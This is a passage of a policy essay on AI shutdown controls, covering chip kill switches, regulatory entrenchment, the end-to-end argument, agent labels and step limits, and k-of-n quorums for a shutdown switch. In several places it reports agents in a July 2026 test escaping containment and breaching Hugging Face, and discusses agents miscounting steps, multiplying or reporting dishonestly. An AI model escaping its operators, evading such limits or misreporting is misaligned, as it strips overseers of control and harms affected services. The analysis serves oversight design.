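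On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia answered publicly on 5 August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a control built permanently into hardware would give hackers a single point to attack, and contrasted it with a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the owner chooses to use. He also recalled the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. Both versions of the Chip Security Act were still in committee at the time.

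Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because it had just regained permission to sell the H20 in China. China also had a reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted to build up domestic chipmakers. But the episode shows that buyers who think a foreign government might disable their chips have a reason to find another supplier, even if the chips contain no switch. A state that uses a chokepoint, or seems about to, encourages others to build around it. Farrell and Newman cite an older case, in which Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War and Germany responded by developing wireless.

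Supporters can fairly reply that a location check is much less intrusive than a remote shutdown, and that the Clipper chip failed partly because of its particular design. But a chip that must report its location to keep its licence already has most of what a remote shutdown needs, so the buyer has to trust that later governments won't extend the location check into a shutdown.

### Protecting the companies that are already large

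The entrenchment objection is that fixed compliance costs favour large companies. Suppose that audits, safety staff and shutdown drills cost any developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend 25 per cent. The same rule would apply to both, but it could drive the start-up out of business.

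A developer of open-weight models can't shut down every copy once anyone has downloaded the weights, so a law requiring it to be able to do so would in effect ban open release. Users would then have to move to closed models served by a few companies, and a central switch can stop those models most easily. A strict shutdown duty could thus increase the concentration of power that makes the switch dangerous.

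In 2024, California debated Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, which covered AI models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if they feared that someone might shut it down. Wiener had by then amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. This made open release possible but exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. A shutdown law can hardly avoid choosing between allowing open release and covering those copies.

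Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill, which fits poorly with the theory that shutdown duties serve large firms. Anthropic had concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

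By 2026 more of the large firms were asking for rules. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies might want rules that block new competitors.

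Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he also thought the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. There is some basis for his concern, since the threshold is a tenth of California's. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, as the California figures suggest, then 10²⁵ cost about $10 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price of computing tends to fall.

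Congress could meet this complaint by raising the threshold or adjusting it over time. Supporters can also point out that a company may ask for a rule out of self-interest and still be right that the rule is needed. A rule that only requires companies to be able to stop their own servers would also cost little to follow, since a start-up that serves its model from a rented cloud can stop it by closing the account. Licences and audits cost much more, so the complaint about entrenchment applies more to Amodei's wider plan than to an emergency switch. But the switch can favour large firms in another way, because companies with good connections in Washington have an advantage if an official can choose which ones to stop.

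Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, so companies would pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids giving an official the power to shut AI systems down, but it applies only after harm has occurred.

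### Many defences instead of one

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to relying on central control at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under human control. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, and want control to rest at the lowest practical level, with users and deployers before developers, and developers before governments.

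Part of their argument is that a model may lack the context to detect misuse. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask an AI to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and the model can't distinguish the fraud from ordinary marketing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA sequences makes a biological attack harder whichever model the attacker used.

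They also think that limiting access makes society brittle. When most applications rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Restrictions are also hard to maintain, because weights can leak and training gets cheaper. A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If restrictions delay wider access by only a few months, society needs to spend that time strengthening its defences. Governments that want a longer delay will have to restrict open models, access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

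Kapoor and Narayanan draw on earlier disputes over software. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was painful, and that teenagers could bring down leading websites.

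The essays' arguments count mainly against licences and long halts, and much less against a narrow emergency stop. The follow-up lists three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on predicted harm, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic procedure. MIRI's worldwide halt clearly has the first two. An order to stop an agent that is already breaking into hospitals doesn't act on a prediction, and it need not bypass normal procedure if Congress has written the power into law, though it still burdens the model's other customers.

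Narayanan and Kapoor write that one form of shutdown power, the threat of losing a licence, helped discipline the makers of self-driving cars, and that Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo largely because it lost its licence. But that power belonged to a regulator for one industry, and using it did not affect other uses of AI.

Supporters of a switch have two good replies. One is that resilience takes a long time and a competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, that American government is poor at this, and that its record so far is "underwhelming". A hospital with weak security today can't use defences that Congress may fund in five years. The other reply is that AI may not stay a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it like earlier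 technologies. The essay doesn't support a switch, though. It argues that slowing down defenders would be a mistake, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reasons.

The breach of Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system which pursued its instructions recklessly would fail tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, so testing was itself the source of danger. On the other hand, Hugging Face reported the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert. Its own defences found the attack first, which is how resilience should work, though they did not prevent it.

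The two authors acknowledge that a compromise is difficult, because spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appears, while central control could worsen the dangers they think more likely. They recommend that governments promote open models and competition cautiously, and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

### States or companies?

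Sacks and Noah both reject a system on Anthropic's terms, but they would replace it with nearly opposite ones. Sacks distrusts an approval system more than the developers. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and he would leave safety to the companies and make them liable for failures. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

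Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear both presidents and chief executives, so they want more government oversight of developers and limits on what governments may do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about government overreach and market concentration, but their remedy includes open models that anyone can download. Releasing such models would make it harder for any small group to keep powerful AI to itself, but it would also give up the ability to stop them. Someone who fears an AI-assisted coup might want to keep that ability.

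Protecting a country from foreign coercion can also increase the danger from its own government. A country that doesn't want to depend on AI that the United States can shut down may build its own data centres and support a national AI company. Washington could then no longer shut down the AI in that country's hospitals, but the country's own government could do so more easily.

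## The end-to-end argument for keeping control at the edges

Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to leave control with users wherever practical has a precedent in the design of the internet. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), three computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked which jobs a communication network should do and which it should leave to the computers attached to it. They argued that some jobs need knowledge that only the programs at the endpoints have, so the network can't do them completely. It can do part of such a job, which may be worthwhile if it makes the system faster.

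The end-to-end argument is a technical claim about where a system can perform a function completely. In the twenty years after it was published, lawyers and engineers drew a political claim from it, that power over the network should stay with its users rather than with whoever runs its core. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. Both bear on AI shutdown controls, because someone has to decide where to place that function too.

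### Careful file transfer

The main example in the 1984 paper is a program that must copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. At A, the program reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets, small blocks of data that travel separately. The network carries the packets to B. Software there puts the data back together, and a second part of the transfer program writes the file to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five things that can go wrong:

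1. A's disk returns wrong data, although the file was correct when A stored it.
2. Software at either end makes a mistake while copying the data.
3. A processor or memory chip has a brief fault during the copying.
4. The network drops a packet, changes some of its bits or delivers it twice.
5. One of the computers crashes partway through.

The network's engineers could solve the fourth problem by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, to every packet. A damaged packet would almost always fail to match its checksum, and the network could send it again. The other four problems would remain, so a program that must be sure of the result needs its own check. After writing the file, B reads it back from the disk, calculates a checksum for the whole file and sends it to A. If it doesn't match the checksum of the original, A starts again.

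This last check catches damage from any source, including the network. The program needs it however good the network is, and a better network only reduces the number of retries. The network engineer Tim Moors points out in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that a damaged file can still have the right checksum by coincidence. "Completely" here therefore means "except for a very small probability".

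An accident at MIT showed how leaving out the final check can corrupt files. Gateway computers connected several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet on its way from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made the whole journey safe, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. Source files of an operating system went through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to correct them by hand, comparing them with old listings.

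The same reasoning applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender when a message had reached the destination computer. This was of little use, because the sending program needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, and only the program at the other end could provide it. An operator who sends a stop command to an AI agent has the same problem. A console that shows the command as delivered doesn't prove that the agent has stopped, and only a bank can confirm that payments the agent queued there won't go out.

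The exception for performance can matter a great deal. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and a program checks only the finished file, a file of *n* packets arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 packets that is about 37 per cent, so the program needs 2.7 attempts on average. For 1,000 packets it is about 0.004 per cent, or some 23,000 attempts. If the network resends each lost packet itself, it sends only about 1 per cent more packets and the file usually arrives the first time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore favour some reliability inside the network, as a trade-off. They warn that a function in a shared layer adds overhead for every program, including programs that don't need it.

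"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls the argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", because a designer has to work out what the ends are and what they want. In a phone call, the ends are two people. Delaying the conversation to resend a damaged packet does more harm than a short gap, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy is worth a delay.

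### Untrustworthy endpoints

The file example assumes that the people at both ends want the file to arrive. By 2000 that was no longer a safe assumption on the internet. *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2000) describes how spam, viruses and deliberate attacks created pressure for controls in the middle of the network. Many organisations already had firewalls, which inspect traffic and reject whatever looks dangerous. Internet service providers wanted to manage what their customers did, and governments wanted to tap or block some communications. Many newer users were also happy to let somebody else look after their software.

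Blumenthal and Clark, a co-author of the 1984 paper, noticed that people had once proposed new network functions to help some application work, but were now as likely to propose them to prevent something. A control that people at the endpoints don't want has to go in the network, because they won't install it voluntarily. The same is true of a control meant to stop an AI agent against its operator's wishes.

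The 1984 paper contains a small example of this. Saltzer and colleagues wanted programs to encrypt their own messages so that they wouldn't have to trust the network with their keys. But an organisation that fears a misbehaving user or program will leak secrets also has a reason to encrypt everything that enters the network. The endpoints can't be relied on for this second purpose, because one of them may be the source of the leak.

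Clark and Blumenthal defend the technical claim but are more careful with the political one. If a repressive government wants to listen to two dissidents talking, most people who grew up with free speech side with the dissidents, but many are less sure if the two are terrorists. The end-to-end argument can't settle whose side to take, because it concerns functions that endpoints can carry out correctly, and a belief in empowering users neither proves nor disproves it. Clark and Blumenthal still value the openness that let people introduce new applications freely, and ask readers to imagine the internet if each one had needed a licence. They would rather rely on software at the edges, backed by law, where that works well enough.

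Their later article, *The end-to-end argument and application design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011), makes trust the main question. The 1984 paper explicitly assumed an unreliable network and implicitly assumed honest, reliable endpoints. If endpoints may be dishonest or unreliable, the best place for a function may change. A mail server can recognise spam better than one recipient can, because it can compare messages sent to many people. It can also stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. An endpoint's own report may be worthless, since a dishonest computer can corrupt a file and return the checksum of the correct version.

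Clark and Blumenthal conclude that functions tend to move to wherever they work most reliably, which may be the middle of the network. Users can also take a function back to the edges. In one of their stories, a volunteer in Africa had to use a mail server that often lost messages, so the volunteer and their correspondents numbered their emails and confirmed each one themselves. The argument is still largely technical, but it now depends on a judgement about whom to trust, and people with different interests will judge differently.

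Moors also thinks trust should decide where control belongs, but he is more critical of the original argument, which he thinks engineers have often accepted as dogma. He opposes leaving congestion control to the endpoints, as TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, does. Congestion is a hard case for edge control because it harms third parties. When the network is crowded, every sender is better off if all of them slow down, but a sender that refuses gets more than its share of the capacity. A developer deciding whether to halt its own model has a similar temptation to keep it running.

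### From a design rule to a claim about power

American lawyers made the political claim explicit in a dispute over cable companies that forced broadband customers to use the companies' own internet service providers. In *The End of End-to-End*, Lemley and Lessig (2001) accepted the engineers' reasoning but mainly defended the social effect of end-to-end design. The network treated all applications alike, so nobody in the middle could favour their own products. An inventor who expects the network's owner to block or capture a successful invention has less reason to invent anything. The owner's ability to interfere is enough to discourage invention, even if the owner never uses it.

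AT&T once had that power over American telephones. For much of the company's history, customers could not lawfully attach devices that did things AT&T didn't offer. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation proposed an early version of the internet's design to the company. AT&T's Jack Osterman told him it couldn't possibly work, and if it did, AT&T was not going to create its own competitor.

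But the government ended AT&T's control. From 1968 the federal regulator increasingly made the company open its network to other firms, and an antitrust case led to its break-up in 1984. Lemley and Lessig therefore don't think that keeping the state out is enough to guarantee freedom at the edges. Applied to AI, their argument would support a law to stop developers or cloud providers from using a shutdown control to hurt competitors. It would also count against letting one official choose which companies may operate, because that official would be the sort of strategic actor they feared.

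Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, turned the idea into a test for laws. They divide the internet into six layers, with the physical cables at the bottom, the software that moves data above them, and applications and content at the top. Under their test, a law should keep the layers separate and act as close as possible to the layer where the problem is. Suppose a country tries to keep out pornography by cutting its main cable link to the rest of the world. The lower layers carry everything above them without distinguishing one use from another, so this also cuts off baseball scores and scholarly papers. People determined to find pornography can still use a satellite link or dial a foreign number.

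Solum and Chung claim that their principle covers everything in the end-to-end principle and also gives guidance on questions the end-to-end principle doesn't address. Their principle starts from a technical fact and leads to advice for lawmakers about where to use power, but not about who should have it.

The end-to-end argument applies rather well to AI. If one customer's agent is sending fraudulent payments, a bank can act at the layer where the problem occurs by refusing them. Shutting down the developer's serving system acts several layers lower, and also stops a hospital's prescription checks that run on it. Cutting power to the data centre acts at the lowest layer, and the agent may start up again somewhere else. But if the model is dangerous whoever uses it, the problem is in the model's own layer, and the developer's control is the closest fit.

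Clark and other engineers returned to the subject in *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002). They doubt that designers can settle such conflicts at all. Users, companies and governments want conflicting things from the internet, and each keeps finding ways around the others. Companies put their staff behind firewalls, for example, and the staff tunnel through them. A rigid design will break, so Clark and colleagues want designs that allow different outcomes in different places and give everyone some choice. They admit that no design is neutral. Their most important goal is still to keep the network open to new applications, so they defend a version of the political claim as well as the technical one.

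Clark and colleagues recommend keeping a dispute in one part of a system from spreading into unrelated parts. Internet names became the subject of trademark fights because the same names identify machines and advertise brands. A shutdown control meant for emergencies could be drawn into similar disputes if officials also used it to enforce export rules or punish late payment. Each new use would give more people a reason to bypass the control, making it less dependable in an emergency. A separate mechanism for each purpose might cost more, but Clark and colleagues accept some technical inefficiency to keep disputes separate.

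Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, based the political claim on generativity, his term for a system's capacity to produce uses that its makers never planned, because anyone can add to it. A personal computer that runs any program is generative, and so is the internet. *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*, his 2008 book, praised this openness but warned that it also lets in malicious software. Users who tire of the damage may demand locked-down devices that run only what the manufacturer approves. Zittrain predicted that such devices would replace general-purpose computers and that new gatekeepers would control them.

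He looked back on the book in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), and said that openness had seemed a good trade-off for a free society, but that nobody had taken responsibility for the problems it caused. So Zittrain wants some restraints, partly to preserve openness. By this reasoning, refusing every control on AI agents may lead to much heavier ones after a disaster.

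Critics answer that none of this follows from a paper about copying files. Solum and Chung cite the law professor Glen Robinson, who wrote in 2002 that framing one such dispute around network architecture "only diverts attention from the issues of economic policy". Moors points out that end-to-end arguments often lead to simple networks but don't require them. The critics are right about the 1984 paper, which never forbade control in the network and gave reasons for some. Lemley and Lessig's claim about innovation has to rest instead on the history of AT&T and the internet, which supports it fairly well as a claim about competition and power.

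### Which stops an endpoint can complete

We can apply the technical test to AI by asking who has enough knowledge and control to carry out each kind of stop and confirm that it worked.

| Stop | Who can complete it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an agent's transaction | The bank or other service that receives the request | The agent can try another service |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The service or employer that issued them | Credentials from other issuers still work |
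| Unplug one deployment | The organisation that runs it | Other organisations' deployments continue |
| Halt a training run | The developer or the data-centre operator | Saved versions of the model remain |
| Recall every copy of an open-weight model | Nobody | Copies that nobody has found keep running |

The bank's refusal of a suspicious payment is much like the final check in careful file transfer. The bank knows the customer's balance and usual payments, and it can phone the customer to confirm. The AI developer may see only that a model has called a payment tool. A central stop can't replace the bank's refusal, because fraudulent payments can still come from a downloaded model or a human thief.

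If the bank needs its own check anyway, a central stop is a performance enhancement in the sense of the 1984 paper, but it can still be very valuable. Suppose the bank's check misses one fraudulent payment in 10,000, and a swarm of agents attempts a million. About 100 will get through. If the developer can stop 99 per cent of the agents before they reach the bank, about one payment will get through. A service with weak defences gains even more. Clark and Blumenthal's point about spam also applies, since a developer may notice a pattern across thousands of services that looks harmless to each.

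A legislature could make edge control mandatory by requiring banks, email hosts and cloud companies to be able to block an agent within a set time, without giving anyone a switch for the whole model. Clark and Blumenthal observed in 2000 that a bank is easier to regulate than its customers, because it is a lasting institution that auditors already inspect. They also noted that either party can end a two-party conversation, but in a conversation among many, one broken participant should not halt everything, so the system has to ignore that participant selectively. That favours blocking the rogue agent over shutting down the model that it shares with the hospital.

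Some services can also reverse what an agent has done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems for people and other agents to report incidents, as well as rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions. A bank may be able to return a payment this way. But nobody can undo the theft of medical records once the thief has read them, so a service can prevent some harms only by refusing the action beforehand.

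Training is different because a model in training need not serve anyone. Banks and hospitals receive no requests that they could refuse, so only whoever controls the machines can stop the run. The developer can do this alone, but if it is unwilling, even well-defended services can't stop the run. The end-to-end argument therefore doesn't rule out Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training.

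As the last row of the table shows, neither an endpoint nor a central authority can recall every copy of an open-weight model. So the failure of edge control is not by itself an argument for a central switch, which has to pass the same test.

### Labels and time limits for agents

A service can refuse AI agents more easily if it can recognise them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 per cent. Most of these agents are presumably harmless, and a shop that blocked them all would lose business.

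Zittrain proposed a partial remedy in 2024, based on how the internet stops packets from circling forever in a badly configured network. Every packet starts with a number called its time to live, which in the usual format can be at most 255. Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the router that reaches zero discards it. Zittrain suggests that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarts it. He worries about agents that keep running after their owners lose interest in them. Somebody might spend $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy wherever the enemy appears online, then forget the grudge while the agent carries on.

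He also suggests labelling the data that an agent sends, to mark it as coming from an agent and give a way to reach the person or program behind it. The label would work like a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without identifying them to every passer-by. A pizza shop that received an unlabelled order for a thousand pizzas would have good reason to question it. The law could encourage labelling by capping the liability of those who use it.

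The packet limit works because the routers, not the packets, keep the count. An agent that counted its own steps could miscount or cheat, so the machine running it or the services it uses would have to do the counting. Agents can also multiply, which packets normally don't do. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, and at each step it makes a copy that inherits the steps remaining. If every copy does the same, there are more than a million agents after 20 steps. If the agents must instead divide the remaining steps among themselves, they can never take more than 20 in total. A useful limit would have to be shared in this way.

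Limiting the number of steps an agent can take does not limit the harm it can do. One agent can delete a database in a single step, while another may need 10,000 steps to check a hospital's prescriptions. But the limit needs no alarm or central operator, so it can end an activity that everyone has forgotten. It also stops useful agents that nobody renews, though at least each one stops separately.

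A reliable label could have eliminated most of the four-day delay between Hugging Face's report of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. But the agents had found their own ways onto the internet, so a label they could leave off would not have helped. OpenAI would have needed equipment that labelled everything leaving its test machines, including traffic by routes it didn't know about. That is nearly as hard as containing the agents. The proposal will help more with ordinary traffic from large, law-abiding companies than with traffic from escaped agents or criminals.

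Labelling agents could also create a new centre of control. If one authority issued all the labels and most services refused unlabelled agents, that authority could stop an agent almost everywhere by cancelling its label. Having several competing issuers would reduce this danger, as would letting each service decide which issuers to accept. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in settings from centralised to decentralised, and considers their effects on privacy and the concentration of power. Work on such systems continues. Zittrain helped organise a workshop on agent infrastructure in March 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the Harvard research centre where he is a director.

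### Where the comparison with the internet fails

The Morris worm was an early sign that the internet's endpoints could be dangerous. In 1988 this program copied itself from computer to computer and spread much further than its author had intended. Zittrain recalls that it was fairly easy to deal with because the internet was small and experts ran the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* notes that security professionals have compared the Hugging Face breach to the worm. In both cases, harmless-looking endpoints did the damage while the network worked as designed. But the worm followed fixed instructions, while the agents of July 2026 looked for new routes and divided up the work.

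This weakens the case for leaving control to an agent's operator, because the operator may be careless and the agent may not report honestly on itself. It doesn't weaken the case for control by the services the agent interacts with, which are also at the edge and have much better reasons than the operator to stop the agent. Hugging Face was one such service, and it noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

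The other difference is that the internet carried data between computers that did their own computing, while a closed AI model runs in the developer's data centres. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026), a former director at the Internet Society argues that AI concentrates intelligence at the core, where the internet had left it at the edges. He defends the political claim, and would like public and cooperative alternatives to the big companies' systems and an easy way for users to switch between systems. Komaitis puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". That is too pessimistic if publicly available models stay only months behind the best, and he counts open and locally run models as exceptions.

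But he is right about the architecture of the leading models, and it changes what edge control can do. On the early internet, a user's program kept running even if the network's operators disapproved of it, although they could cut the connection. A hospital that uses a closed model can refuse the model's advice, revoke its access or unplug it, but it can't keep the model running if the developer turns it off. Edge control lets the hospital stop using the model but doesn't protect it if someone else wrongly shuts the model down.

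To get that protection, the hospital would have to run an open-weight model on its own chips, or at least keep one ready. A criminal who downloaded the same model would be protected too.

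## The case for dividing the switch among several holders

Edge control can't halt a training run, so anyone who wants that option needs a central control. But that control can be divided among several people. Under a quorum rule, written k-of-n, a command takes effect only if at least k of the n keyholders agree. Armed forces have worked for decades on a similar problem, deciding who can set off a nuclear weapon.

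### Always and never

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if its owner can always use it, even after a devastating first strike. But one unauthorised explosion could start a war, so the weapons must never go off without a valid order. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a US Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) that this "always/never dilemma" has no single best solution. For example, if junior officers can launch on their own authority, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer could start a war.

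For an AI shutdown control, a missed stop is a failure of "always", and a wrongful stop is a failure of "never".

The two-person rule is a common answer to the dilemma. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, it requires two or more people to agree on a step involving nuclear weapons, at various points in the chain of command. Another answer is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters a code. Soldiers guarding a weapon near a battlefield don't have the code, so neither they nor a thief can use it.

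Both measures mainly help with "never", and they can make "always" harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer acts wrongly in 5 per cent of attempts to trick or bribe them and fails to carry out 10 per cent of proper orders. If two such officers must agree, the chance that both act wrongly falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails to carry out a proper order rises to 19 per cent.

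The two-person rule may also fail to constrain the most powerful person. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that several nuclear-armed countries concentrate the legal authority to order an attack, although the rule is common further down the chain of command. Similarly, requiring two engineers to enter a shutdown command protects an AI company against a rogue engineer, but not against a chief executive who can give orders to both.

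Feaver also describes a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason they give them to find workarounds that the commanders may not know about. Engineers who can't reach their keyholders at night might write a private script that cuts off the servers, which would let one person bypass the company's five-person quorum.

### Splitting a secret

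A computer can enforce a quorum by checking for several separate signatures, or by using a single key divided among several people so that no one person holds it. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a simple way to divide such a key.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. We draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If three people must agree, we use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a person's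 point from giving any hint of the secret.

Threshold secret sharing tolerates the loss or theft of some shares. With a 3-of-5 split, any three holders can recover the key if the other two lose their shares, and a thief who steals two shares cannot recover it. But combining three shares recreates the complete key, and whoever controls the computer used to do this could copy it. Newer threshold signature schemes avoid this risk by having each holder produce part of a signature without assembling the key.

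### The keys to the internet's root

The internet's domain name system (DNS) has used a quorum of this kind since 2010. DNS translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the answer. The chain of signatures ends at one root key, which has its own always/never problem. A thief with the key could forge answers that computers would accept as genuine. If nobody could use it, the signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would reject genuine answers.

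An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at secure sites in Virginia and California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. If the devices at a site fail, staff can restore the key from encrypted backups, but they need any five of the seven shares into which the operator has split another secret. The policy publishes the PIN that all the officers' smartcards share, 11223344, so security depends on the cards, the safes and the people.

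The officers meet at a signing ceremony about four times a year. The ceremony on 30 April 2026 produced signed material for July to September. It was scheduled for four and a half hours, with the next day in reserve. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) links to the script, the computer logs and footage from three cameras. The system can also handle major changes. ICANN replaced the root key itself on 11 October 2026 as planned, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), although some systems reportedly had problems.

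This is good evidence that independent holders can reliably share a key for years, but not that they can act in an emergency. The policy doesn't require the operator to be able to hold a ceremony on less than 30 days' notice. The system can be this slow because the officers sign months ahead, but nobody can sign in advance for an emergency they haven't foreseen.

The 2020 pandemic showed how easily independence can disappear. The officers couldn't travel, so staff considered having them send in their keys, or drilling open their deposit boxes, to get their credentials. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. In the end four officers sent in their keys, and Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff acted as their surrogates.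 ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that ICANN gave the credentials to different employees, streamed the ceremony and let the officers take part remotely. ICANN also signed nine months of material instead of three, to avoid another ceremony that year. These were sensible precautions, but for one day everyone holding the credentials worked for the same employer.

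*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option that the US government considered in 2008, before the root was signed, would have divided control further by giving fragments of the root key to several separate organisations. Today, the outsiders unlock a device that ICANN's affiliate houses and maintains. Anyone designing a quorum for AI would face the same choice, since five people who approve a stop still depend on whoever runs the machine that carries it out.

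### What a quorum gains

If each holder of an AI shutdown switch has the same error rates as the officers, each fails to act in 10 per cent of real emergencies and wrongly acts in 5 per cent of attempts to misuse the switch. A system with a single holder has those same error rates.

With five independent holders and a 3-of-5 rule, a stop is missed only if at least three holders fail to act. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that exactly three fail is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose three holders from five. Including the cases where four or five fail brings the total to about 0.86 per cent. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop, the same calculation gives about a 0.12 per cent chance of a wrongful stop.

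| Holders who must agree | Missed stops | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 10% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

The 3-of-5 rule cuts missed stops to about a twelfth of the single holder's rate and wrongful stops to about a fortieth. Requiring more of the holders to agree reduces wrongful stops but increases missed ones, while adding holders can reduce both if they really are independent.

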